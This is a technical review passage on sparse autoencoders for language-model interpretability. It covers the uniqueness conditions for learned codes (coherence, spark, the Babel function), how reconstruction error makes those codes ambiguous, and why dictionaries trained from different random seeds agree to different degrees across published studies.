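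A sensible test therefore first merges each opposite pair into a single direction whose coefficient may be negative. If the merged dictionary's spark exceeds 2k, every activation has at most one nonnegative k-sparse code in which no opposite pair fires together. For pairs that are only nearly opposite, the merging is approximate because it replaces two slightly different lines with one.

Nelson and colleagues treat near-opposite pairs as a barrier to identifiability because their absolute cosine is close to 1 and the classical theory allows negative codes. By the merging argument, exactly opposite pairs need not be a barrier in themselves, but they make the standard test useless until someone removes them. Near-duplicates remain a problem after merging.

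#### How common are opposite pairs?

Zhu and colleagues expect pairs of opposite decoder directions wherever a network represents two opposites, such as male and female, as the ends of one axis. Their AbsTopK SAE keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs, so one latent can cover the whole axis. In a demonstration with pairs of sentences that differed in one word, a single latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

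Nelson and colleagues credit Zhu and colleagues with finding opposite pairs in trained dictionaries, but Zhu and colleagues infer the pairs from the sign constraint and do not count them. Their experiments support this inference indirectly. Across four language models, AbsTopK mostly reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same k. It also scored higher than TopK and JumpReLU at removing spurious correlations in all eight model-and-layer combinations tested. However, better reconstruction would be likely whether or not trained dictionaries contain opposite pairs, because F signed latents can do everything that 2F nonnegative latents in opposite pairs can, which effectively doubles the size of AbsTopK's dictionary.

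The synthetic experiments of Michaud and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When a feature occupied d dimensions and varied in strength, extra latents stopped helping after about 2d. They interpret this as the SAE learning a positive and a negative latent for each of d axes. Nobody seems to have published a count of these opposite pairs for a language model. A histogram of nearest neighbours would not reveal them, because the direction opposite to a latent is its farthest neighbour.

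### From pairs to groups

The sharper version of the coherence test sums the absolute cosines between one direction and several others. The *Babel function* μ₁(r) is the largest such sum for r others, so μ₁(1) is the ordinary coherence. Codes that are k-sparse are unique if μ₁(2k − 1) < 1.

Suppose that one pair has a cosine of 0.5 and all others are at most 0.04. The coherence test certifies only k = 1. The Babel function is at most 0.5 + 0.04(r − 1), which stays below 1 up to r = 13, so the Babel test certifies k = 7. The Babel test helps little with a random dictionary. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the nine largest absolute cosines of a typical direction add up to more than 1, so the test fails at k = 5. If a dictionary contains an exact duplicate, the test fails even at k = 1.

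*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used the Babel function to compare five kinds of SAE on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each had 1,000 latents, with about 10 active at a time. Four were ordinary SAEs, whose encoders choose all the active latents in a single pass. The fifth chose them one at a time using matching pursuit, a simpler form of orthogonal matching pursuit, subtracting each chosen direction's contribution before choosing the next.

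The matching-pursuit SAE learned the most coherent dictionary, but the latents it used together were less coherent than those the other SAEs used together. Among the four ordinary SAEs, those with more coherent dictionaries also used more coherent latents together, with ReLU the most coherent on both measures and TopK the least.

The encoding method matters when two decoder directions are close. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ have a cosine of 0.97 and that the activation is a·d₁. An encoder that takes inner products with the decoder directions gets a for the first latent and 0.97a for the second. TopK would keep both if k is at least 2, and the reconstruction would be almost twice as long as the activation. Matching pursuit subtracts a·d₁ first, which leaves a residual of zero, so it does not select d₂. A single-pass SAE can avoid the double counting either by keeping its decoder directions apart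 or by letting its encoder weights differ from them. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives evidence that the encoder weights do differ. The mean cosine between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction was only 0.57, and it tended to be lower for latents with a close neighbour.

Costa and colleagues repeated the comparison on four vision models, but they describe the result inconsistently, so the MNIST comparison is firmer evidence. In the figure caption, they report the same finding as for MNIST. In the text, they report low Babel scores for the matching-pursuit dictionaries and higher scores for the latents used together. They probably swapped the two in the text, because they also call the dictionaries "globally coherent" there, which by their own definition means high scores.

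The classical conditions cover every possible combination of latents, so low coherence among the latents that fire together does not satisfy them. It is relevant to the weaker question of whether the conditions hold for the combinations that occur.

### Training for orthogonality

Several groups have tried to reduce coherence during training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise high cosines between latents to stop separate features from merging into one latent and specialised latents from taking over part of a general latent's role. To reduce computation, they compare latents only within chunks of the decoder, as *MetaSAEs* (2026) notes. *MetaSAEs* penalises a decoder direction if a second, much smaller dictionary can rebuild it from a few of its own directions. This targets mixtures that pairwise cosines can miss. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse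 Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) makes the encoder weights of each top-level latent nearly orthogonal to the decoder directions of the other top-level latents, which does not directly limit the cosines between decoder directions.

Miller and colleagues wanted to change one concept inside a model without disturbing others, which is difficult when decoder directions are aligned. They started from a trained TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned it with a penalty on the sum of squared cosines between decoder directions. They then froze the decoder and fine-tuned the language model around it. Computing the full penalty would take a lot of compute, so each training step used 1,024 randomly chosen latents out of 65,536. Any given pair came up about once in 4,100 steps.

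The sum of squared cosines fell steadily as the penalty grew from zero. To test interventions, Miller and colleagues took 30 grade-school maths problems and replaced the latent for one man's first name with the latent for another's, using 12 names in all. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the penalty helps with this kind of editing, but the experiment did not test whether the codes or the dictionary became any closer to unique.

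There is reason to doubt that they did. Miller and colleagues define self-coherence in their main analysis as the mean squared cosine. The proof of the Welch bound also sets a minimum for this mean, which is 0.000419 for a dictionary of their shape. A random dictionary has a mean of 1/2,304, or 0.000434, less than 4% above the minimum. A decoder's mean can therefore be close to the minimum while its largest cosine is about six times the Welch bound. One pair of identical directions, which reduces the spark to 2, would raise the mean by only about one part in a million.

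### Does high coherence rule out a canonical dictionary?

Miller and colleagues go further in their discussion of related work, writing that the self-coherence observed in SAEs is so high that "finding a canonical dictionary is impossible". The theorem in their appendix does not support this. That theorem is the coherence test, with μ defined as the largest absolute cosine, and proves only that codes are unique when coherence is low enough. It implies nothing about dictionaries that fail the test, as the random dictionary with 4,096 directions illustrates.

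Their own numerical example makes the point more sharply. To study interference, they built three dictionaries of 12 directions in 8 dimensions:

- The dictionary with the lowest self-coherence, 0.071, consists of eight perpendicular axes and four directions that each lie in the plane of two axes. Each of the four forms a dependent set with its two axes, so the spark is 3 and codes are unique only for k = 1. The largest absolute cosine works out at 0.95.
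- A random dictionary has a self-coherence of 0.138, nearly twice as high. Its spark is 9 with probability 1, so its codes are unique up to k = 4.
- In the third dictionary every direction is a small perturbation of the same vector, and the self-coherence is 0.855. If the perturbations are random, the spark is again 9.

The dictionary with the lowest self-coherence is thus the worst of the three for exact uniqueness. Requiring nonnegative codes does not fix this, because one of the four added directions is a positively weighted sum of its two axes.

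The claim also conflates the code with the dictionary. Coherence bears on whether a known dictionary gives unique codes, and Garfinkle and Hillar's example with six directions in five dimensions shows that data can determine a dictionary even when some of its codes are not unique. Miller and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues in support, but Leask and colleagues plot decoder cosines between SAEs of different sizes. For each latent in a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, they show the highest cosine with any latent in an SAE with 768. A high value means that the larger SAE has relearned a direction found in the smaller one, which is evidence of agreement between the two SAEs, not of coherence within either dictionary.

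Reconstruction error can still make close directions interchangeable. If two directions have a cosine of 0.97, replacing one with the other and rescaling it leaves an error of about 24% of that latent's contribution. When the contribution is a fifth as long as the whole activation, the error is just under 5% of the activation's length. An SAE whose reconstruction error is larger than this could use either latent and fit about equally well. Near-duplicates among live latents can therefore make codes unstable. Their absence would not guarantee stability, because a group of directions can be nearly linearly dependent even when no two of them are close.

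## Are the activations sparse enough for spark-type bounds?

In the SAEs examined so far, the coherence test can guarantee a unique representation with at most about 26 active latents. The spark condition allows many more, up to N/2 in the best case.

Nonnegative codes have the same limit. For even N, the linear dependences among any N + 2 directions form a space of at least two dimensions, so a dependence v can change continuously into −v without passing through zero. The positive and negative weights swap places along the way, so at some point there are at most N/2 + 1 of each. At that point, the positive weights and the negative weights (with signs reversed) are two nonnegative codes with the same reconstruction. An SAE with more than N/2 active latents therefore always has some non-unique codes.

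### Measured densities

The number of active latents in published SAEs is well below the ceiling. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs with between 16,384 and about a million latents, each at several levels of sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2. *Sparse but Wrong* varies the density of SAEs for two models, and the table gives the density that worked best for one of them.

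| Model | SAEs | N | F | Active latents | N/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Gerasimov and colleagues | 768 | 16,384 | 29 to 93 | 384 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | *Sparse but Wrong* | 2,048 | 32,768 | about 200 | 1,024 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Miller and colleagues | 2,304 | 65,536 | 20 | 1,152 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lieberum and colleagues | 2,304 | 262,144 | 121 on average | 1,152 |
| Qwen3-4B | Zhu and colleagues | 2,560 | 40,960 | 256 | 1,280 |
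| Gemma 2 9B | Lieberum and colleagues | 3,584 | 16,384 to 524,288 | about 50 on average | 1,792 |

None of these SAEs reaches a quarter of its ceiling. An SAE has to be deliberately dense to exceed its ceiling, like the one with 2,000 active latents that *Sparse but Wrong* includes for Gemma 2 2B. The table omits Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE because OpenAI has not published the dimension of GPT-4's activations.

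The Gemma Scope figures are averages, so some tokens have more active latents, but the averages limit how many tokens can exceed the ceiling. If more than 10.5% of tokens had 1,153 or more active latents, those tokens alone would push the average above 121. At least 89% of tokens are therefore within the ceiling for that Gemma 2 2B SAE, and at least 97% for the Gemma 2 9B SAEs.

### Why almost any decoder passes

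The spark condition can fail even when k is below N/2, but in exact arithmetic it nearly always holds. Garfinkle and Hillar explain why with a polynomial. A set of 2k directions is linearly dependent exactly when every 2k × 2k determinant formed from its rows is zero, or equivalently, when the sum of their squares is zero. Multiplying these sums over all sets of 2k directions gives one polynomial in the entries of D, which is nonzero exactly when the spark condition holds. For N ≥ 2k, some matrices give a nonzero value, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, so the matrices that fail the spark condition have volume zero.

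For the same reason, the exact spark is almost uninformative about a trained SAE. If a decoder with 768 rows contains a thousand pairs of identical directions, its spark is 2. Adding random noise of about one millionth to every entry raises the spark to 769, the highest possible value, with probability 1, but moves each direction by only about 0.003% of its length. The SAE behaves as before, and the duplicates are still interchangeable in practice.

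### Directions that share a plane

The exceptions are dictionaries with special structure. Any r + 1 vectors in an r-dimensional subspace are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with r + 1 directions in such a subspace has spark at most r + 1. The spark condition then fails for every k above r/2, whatever the other directions are. For k = 64, a single such group with r ≤ 127 violates the condition.

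The smallest interesting case is r = 2. Put three unit-length directions in a plane, with d₁ at 0°, d₂ at 60° and d₃ at 120°. Then d₂ = d₁ + d₃, so the spark is at most 3 and codes are unique only for k = 1. With two active latents,

a·d₁ + b·d₂ = (a + b)·d₁ + b·d₃

for any positive a and b. Both codes are nonnegative, and both have two active latents. The four directions in three dimensions that served as an earlier example also had colliding codes, but only for activations on particular lines. Here every activation between d₁ and d₂ has two codes. An L1 penalty would favour the first, whose activations add up to a + b instead of a + 2b, but a TopK limit treats them alike.

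Three directions spaced 120° apart avoid this problem. Their only dependence is d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so any second nonnegative code must have all three latents active. Five evenly spaced directions bring the ambiguity back, because any activation between two neighbours has three different two-latent codes. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored its five features in this pentagon. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 8% of inputs. On those inputs, the activation doesn't determine which features are active. A network's true features can therefore fail the spark condition, even if an SAE recovers their directions perfectly.

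Gerasimov and colleagues tested how well SAEs learn such a dictionary. They took 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them generic and 20 in a common plane, and made each sample by adding up eight of them. Eight is half the ceiling of 16, but the spark is at most 3. They trained TopK SAEs from several random seeds. A learned direction counted as reappearing if another run had one with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The generic directions reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true ones. Those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

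The damage was mostly confined to the group that caused the low spark. But ambiguity within the plane cannot fully explain the low rate. If every run had just four latents in the plane, spaced 90° apart, any direction in the plane would have been within 45° of one of them, a cosine of at least about 0.71, which counts as a match. The runs must have had fewer or less evenly spaced latents in the plane, or latents tilted out of it.

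Real decoders are unlikely to contain exactly flat groups, although there is evidence that some of their latents are concentrated in fewer dimensions than the rest. The practical concern is how close a group is to flat relative to the reconstruction error.

### How reconstruction error blurs the code

Gerasimov and colleagues report that a TopK SAE with k = 64 explains 89.2% of the variance of GPT-2's activations. The mean squared error is therefore 10.8% of the mean squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. Taking square roots, the typical error is √0.108, or about 0.33, times the typical distance from the mean. If the 64 active directions were perpendicular and equally strong, the error would have the same squared length as the combined contribution of about eight active latents.

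The smallest singular value s of a group of directions measures how close the group is to being linearly dependent. It is the length of the shortest vector the group can produce with weights whose squares add up to 1, and it is zero if the group is dependent. For a group of 2k directions, the weights that produce this shortest vector can be scaled until the vector has length 2ε. Putting half of the scaled weights in one code and the other half, with signs reversed, in a second code gives two k-sparse codes that differ by 2ε/s and whose reconstructions are 2ε apart. An activation midway between the reconstructions is within ε of both. If half of the weights are positive, putting those in the first code makes both codes nonnegative.

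The table applies this formula to three of the TopK SAEs. Their singular values are unpublished, so it uses the typical value for 2k random directions, about 1 − √(2k/N).

| k | Unexplained variance | Error ε | s for 2k random directions | Possible difference between codes, 2ε/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.138 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| 64 | 0.108 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| 80 | 0.098 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 1.15 |

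With nearly perpendicular directions, the whole code has a length of about 0.94. The possible difference is larger than that in all three rows, so a reconstruction this accurate does not guarantee that two codes have anything in common. Even perpendicular directions, with s = 1, would allow a difference of 0.66 at k = 64. Increasing k reduces both the error and s, and in this calculation the net effect is a larger possible difference. Some groups in a random dictionary have a much smaller s than the typical group, and a trained decoder with clusters of similar directions probably has groups with an even smaller s.

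This is the worst case, in which the error points along the group's weakest combination. If the error, which has length 0.33, pointed in a random direction, its component in the space spanned by the 64 active latents would have length of only about 0.09. This would change the code by roughly 10% if the same latents stayed active. But a trained SAE's errors are not random, because they consist of whatever its latents capture poorly.

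Satisfying the spark condition narrowly helps little, as the three directions in a plane show. Tilting d₂ out of the plane by 6° makes the three directions independent, with a smallest singular value of about 0.06. A latent of average strength in the k = 64 SAE contributes a vector of length 0.12, so replacing d₂ at that strength with d₁ and d₃ moves the reconstruction by about 0.012. If this shift is perpendicular to the existing error, the squared error rises by about 0.1%. The two codes therefore have nearly the same training loss, although one has a single active latent and the other has two.

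Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error also depends on a token's position, staying close to zero for the first few tokens of a sequence and then rising quickly. All else being equal, codes near the beginning of a text are therefore better determined than later ones. They also measured how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. This test could distinguish two codes whose reconstructions differ by 2ε, because the later layers would receive noticeably different inputs, but not the two codes in the tilted example, whose reconstructions are almost identical.

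When the dictionary is also unknown, there is a second source of uncertainty. In the theorem of Garfinkle and Hillar, the sum of the absolute differences between two matched codes is at most

ε(1 + C‖z‖₁)/(L − Cε)

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations, and L is the smallest singular value of any group of 2k directions, divided by √(2k). The bound applies only when Cε is less than L. If k = 64 and no group is worse than a typical random one, L is about 0.05, and an error of 0.33 on every sample would require C to be below 0.16. In the simplest case, k = 1, C is the reciprocal of the smallest activation in the samples, so it would be below 0.16 only if every activation were more than six times an activation vector's typical distance from the mean.

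### Latents that fire on most inputs

Some latents can fire often even when the average density is low. Lieberum and colleagues counted how often each latent fired over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Most latents fired less often in wider SAEs, but a cluster of extremely frequent ones remained. Other researchers have found similar clusters in TopK SAEs.

For a known dictionary, such latents make uniqueness slightly easier. If the same m latents are active in every code being considered, any two codes can differ in at most 2k − m entries, so the spark only needs to exceed 2k − m.

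For an unknown dictionary, they cause trouble. Suppose that latents 1 and 2 are active on every input, with activations a and b, and that b is always at least a/2. Then

a·d₁ + b·d₂ = a·(d₁ + d₂/2) + (b − a/2)·d₂

so replacing d₁ with a mixture of the two directions (and rescaling it to unit length) changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. A limit on k therefore cannot determine the direction of the first latent.

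Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimum of the L1 objective must satisfy. If at least one of two latents is active on every input, the two cannot form a stable optimum with closely aligned directions, because merging them would lower the loss. They can, however, have opposite directions. Dorrell uses a model in which the data vary along a single line to attribute the opposite pairs often found in trained SAEs to the objective itself. At least one latent in such a pair fires on almost every input, even if the underlying quantity in the network is a single continuous variable that is not sparse.

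### When k itself is wrong

A smaller k makes all of these uniqueness conditions easier to satisfy. But *Sparse but Wrong* shows that when k is too small, training can produce the wrong directions, even if the true ones satisfy every classical condition.

Its main synthetic example has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with correlated firing and an average of 11 active at once. Perpendicular directions are linearly independent, so the codes are unique for every k. An SAE with k = 11 recovered the features, but with k = 5 every latent mixed several of them. The k = 5 SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary when it was also limited to five latents.

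To see why, suppose that features i and j are both active, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but the limit allows only latent i to be active. If latent i has the correct direction, the SAE misses feature j and its squared error is mⱼ². Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount t reduces this error by about 2t·mᵢmⱼ. On other inputs the tilt increases the error, but only in proportion to t². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum.

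A latent that mixes two features can give a much lower error than one that matches a single feature. Suppose two features have strength 1 when active. The first occurs alone 40% of the time, and both occur together 40% of the time. With k = 1 and the correct directions, the average squared error is 0.4. Changing the first latent to a mixture of the first and second features in the ratio 3 to 2 reduces the error to 0.154.

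The proof leaves out the SAE's bias. It implies that a latent tilts towards any feature it sometimes has to stand in for, but in the experiments, latents tilted away from features that were negatively correlated with their own and did not tilt when there was no correlation. A learned bias would explain both results. The bias can supply the missing feature's average contribution, so tilting a latent helps only by predicting departures from that average, and the sign of the correlation determines the direction of those departures.

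Too large a k also led to mixing, but many latents remained correct. The SAE recovered the true features when k started too high and was lowered to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when k started too low and was raised to 11.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* estimates it indirectly from the mean absolute cosine between decoder directions and the accuracy of simple classifiers that predict labelled properties from a few latents. On more than 100 classification tasks, accuracy peaked for SAEs with around 200 active latents in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The estimate for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250, whereas most open SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents.

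The evidence that many SAEs are too sparse is stronger than the evidence for any exact best number of active latents. Some of the cosine curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and classification accuracy measures how well latents match concepts that people chose to label. The best density also depends on the size of the dictionary. In the synthetic example, an SAE with 25 latents did best near k = 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. At 750 active latents in Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to become purer while others seemed to become more mixed, so a single k may not suit them all.

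A density of 250 is still far below the limit of 1,152 for Gemma 2 2B, but it makes the codes harder to determine. Going from 50 to 200 active latents lowers the smallest singular value of a typical random group of 2k directions from 0.79 to 0.58. The reconstruction error would then have to fall by about a quarter to keep the codes as well determined as before.

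## How much do autoencoders trained from different seeds disagree?

Researchers can test whether training determines a dictionary by repeating the training from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs shared only 42% of their latents, while Song and colleagues reported an average similarity of about 0.80. The two figures come from different measures and from SAEs trained in different ways.

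### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so researchers comparing two SAEs must first decide which latents correspond. Most compare decoder directions. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* credits Nanda with the reason, which is that a latent's decoder direction determines its downstream effect, whereas its encoder weights have to both detect its own feature and limit interference from others.

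The simplest measure is maximum cosine similarity, which is the highest cosine between a given latent in the first SAE and any latent in the second. Several latents in the first SAE can match the same latent in the second. If two latents in the first each have a cosine of 0.9 with a single latent in the second, both count as found, although the second SAE has only one latent where the first has two.

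The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. In the example, one of the two latents gets the close partner and the other has to take whatever is left. Song and colleagues average the absolute cosines of the best pairing and call the result the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC:

PW-MCC(D, D′) = (1/F) · max over π of Σᵢ |⟨dᵢ, d′π(i)⟩|

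Here the directions have unit length, and π ranges over all one-to-one pairings of the F latents in D with the F latents in D′. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are the same up to order and sign, but even then, matching latents may fire on different inputs.

The running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of F. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported in a blog post that matching two SAEs of 131,072 latents took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory. The measure that needs less compute usually gives the same answer. Paulo and Belrose found that using it left the share of matched latents essentially unchanged. In the 96-seed study by Gerasimov and colleagues, the sets of latents matched by the two methods overlapped by 98%.

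Two latents usually count as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which is an angle of at most about 46°. This threshold is lenient, because if one direction replaces another at that angle, even the best rescaling leaves an error 71% as long as the original latent's contribution. Pairs below the threshold mostly differ in meaning too. Song and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the explanations of paired latents were. The average was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, with 20 pairs rated in each range.

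Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They pair latents with the Hungarian algorithm twice, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights. A latent counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. According to EleutherAI's post, the 0.7 threshold excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two pairings disagree.

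### What random dictionaries would score

With 32,768 random candidates in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15, which is 4.1 standard deviations above zero. The threshold of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations above zero, so no pair reaches it by chance.

However, trained decoders are not spread evenly over all dimensions, so uniformly random directions are too weak a baseline. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, the latents whose encoder and decoder pairings disagreed still had an average similarity of 0.33. Random directions would reach that level in about 150 dimensions. Even in a 100-dimensional subspace, the best match between random directions would typically be only about 0.4.

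In low dimensions, chance accounts for much more of the score. The table compares Song and colleagues' results with rough estimates of the average absolute cosine between two random dictionaries after one-to-one matching. The scores in the top row compare learned directions with the true ones, and those in the other rows compare runs with each other.

| Data | N | F | By chance | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
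| Synthetic | 8 | 16 | 0.6 | 0.97 for TopK, 0.63 for L1 |
| Synthetic | 20 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.60 to 0.67 for TopK |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 16,384 | 0.14 | 0.82 for TopK, 0.47 for L1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 65,536 | 0.09 | 0.79 for TopK, 0.57 for L1 |

The L1-trained SAE in the top row recovered the true dictionary barely better than a random dictionary would have. The runs in 20 dimensions are only a little more informative. Their data came from 800 true directions, and the 80 learned directions matched these with an average score of about 0.74. But with so many candidates in so few dimensions, 80 random directions would score about 0.67. On language models, every kind of SAE scores far above chance, so different seeds do not produce unrelated dictionaries.

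### The 42% result

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the random initialisation differed. When latents were matched across runs, the pairs formed two clusters by similarity, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated latents. By the researchers' rule for counting a latent as shared, two runs shared 42% of their latents.

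EleutherAI's earlier blog post reported 53% for the same model, layer, dictionary size, number of tokens and matching rule. Neither account explains the difference, so the figure may depend on training details that they do not describe.

With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Only about 1% would have none if every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run, so latents differ greatly in how reproducible they are. If 42% is typical of all pairs of runs, the latents that reappear at all do so in about two thirds of the other runs on average. Paulo and Belrose also fitted curves to the share of latents without a counterpart as the number of runs grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique to their run however many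 runs were added, but nine runs are too few to establish this.

Several training choices affected the overlap:

- SAEs with more latents shared a smaller fraction of them.
- Raising k reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at comparable sparsity. (A Gated SAE decides whether a latent fires separately from how strongly.)
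- The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and lower in the early layers and the last one.

The lowest figure, 30%, came from TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B. The threshold is not the only cause of the low overlap in large dictionaries. When EleutherAI counted every latent whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed, regardless of cosine similarity, more than 30% of the latents in the 131,072-latent SAEs still had pairings that disagreed.

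#### Unshared latents that have a clear meaning

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unshared latents are noise. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to tell texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well.

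One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run has a similarity of only 0.10 to it and fires on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose their examples for the contrast between the two scores, so the examples do not show how common such cases are. Still, a single run evidently misses some features that a person would recognise, which counts against treating any one dictionary as complete.

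### Higher agreement elsewhere

Song and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream (the main activations that pass between layers) of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They used 500 million tokens, with three seeds for Pythia and two for Gemma. For each design, they tried six sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC.

| Design | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents |
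|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The JumpReLU scores show how much agreement can depend on the model and training settings, even with the same design. Song and colleagues chose the settings for high agreement, so the table shows the agreement each design can reach under favourable conditions, not what a typical published SAE achieves. They present the TopK result as evidence that high consistency is attainable.

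They also attribute the 30% overlap to "Standard SAEs", their name for L1-trained ones, but Paulo and Belrose obtained that figure with TopK. This error would make switching to TopK look like the remedy.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had already found high agreement in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained L1-penalised SAEs on GPT-2 small from different seeds, plotted each latent's maximum cosine similarity with the latents of another run, and concluded that the runs learned similar features. Their seed also changed the sample of training text, which makes their test harder than Paulo and Belrose's.

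Paulo and Belrose say the overlap in such earlier work was more than 90%, and suggest that it was higher because the SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. Size does not explain Braun and colleagues' result well, because their dictionary was not much smaller than the 32,768-latent dictionaries that shared 42% of their latents. It started with 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 of them still fired after training.

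In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the training objective had a large effect on how much seeds disagreed. A second kind of SAE, trained to preserve the language model's output distribution without having to reconstruct the activation, learned considerably different latents from different seeds. When they added a penalty on reconstruction error in the later layers, the runs agreed again. Apparently, many different dictionaries can produce the same output, and requiring them to reproduce internal activations rules out many of them.

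### How much of the gap the measures explain

An average and a share can give very different impressions of the same data. Consider two invented pairs of SAEs:

- In one pair, 40% of the latents match perfectly and the other 60% have a cosine of 0.67. The average is 0.80, but the share at or above 0.7 is only 40%.
- In the other, 75% match perfectly and 25% have a cosine of 0.20. The average is again 0.80, but the share is 75%.

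An average of 0.80 is compatible with any share from a third to 100%, so on these numbers alone, Song and colleagues' result would not contradict a share of 42%.

Their more detailed figures narrow the range. In one comparison of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, 13,640 of about 16,400 matched pairs had cosines above 0.58. Given the average cosine of 0.82, between 54% and 83% of pairs must have been above 0.7. So the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues would score above 42% even when measured by the share of pairs that match, at least if only the decoder has to match. Gerasimov and colleagues, who also compare only decoder directions, found that latents of a 16,384-latent SAE on GPT-2 reappeared about 75% of the time.

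The reverse conversion gives a similar answer. For Paulo and Belrose's pair of 32,768-latent SAEs, the average similarity was 0.72 among latents whose two pairings agreed and 0.33 among the rest, so the overall average is at most 0.72, below 0.82. These similarities seem to combine encoder and decoder cosines, so the figure for the decoder alone may be somewhat higher. The different measures exaggerate the gap, but the SAEs themselves probably also differ in how closely they agree.

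Dictionary size may account for part of the remaining difference on Pythia-160M, since Paulo and Belrose used twice as many latents as Song and colleagues and found that overlap falls with size. Size cannot explain all of it, because Song and colleagues obtained 0.79 with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Training length does not explain it either, because Paulo and Belrose trained on sixteen times as many tokens, which by their own findings should have increased the overlap. The remaining possible explanations are the choice of k, the part of the network and other details of the training recipe, but no published experiment has varied these one at a time between the two setups.

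The two groups also disagree about which design is more reproducible. L1-trained SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's GPT-2 experiments, but came last in Song and colleagues' table. Dead latents could explain some of this. They receive little or no training, so they should match only at about the chance level, but the PW-MCC weights all latents equally. Song and colleagues report that their L1 SAE had more latents that rarely or never fire. If 40% of its latents were dead and matched at 0.14, its overall score of 0.47 would imply an average similarity of about 0.70 for the rest. The best L1 penalty on Pythia-160M was also the largest they tried, so a still larger one might have scored higher. The evidence does not yet support a general ranking of TopK and L1 on agreement.

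Researchers comparing SAEs also have to make sure that the seeds differ. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Some of the similarity between those SAEs may therefore come from the shared seed.

### Why agreement falls as k rises

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement drops at higher k, which is the direction the uniqueness theorems suggest, but the theorems do not predict the k at which it drops. For a generic decoder, the coherence test fails and the spark condition holds for every k between about 15 and 384.

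The Hillar–Sommer theorem, which concerns the dictionary itself, stops applying at an even smaller k. With 32,768 latents, the smaller of its two sample counts is about 1.6 billion for k = 2 and 23 trillion for k = 3, so eight billion tokens are too few for any k above 2. The theorem therefore cannot explain why agreement differs between two much larger values of k.

Stability under reconstruction error worsens gradually as k rises. This could also make the dictionary less reproducible, because training adjusts each decoder direction according to the codes. Of the classical quantities, stability fits the observation best, but it is a conjecture that unstable codes lead to different dictionaries.

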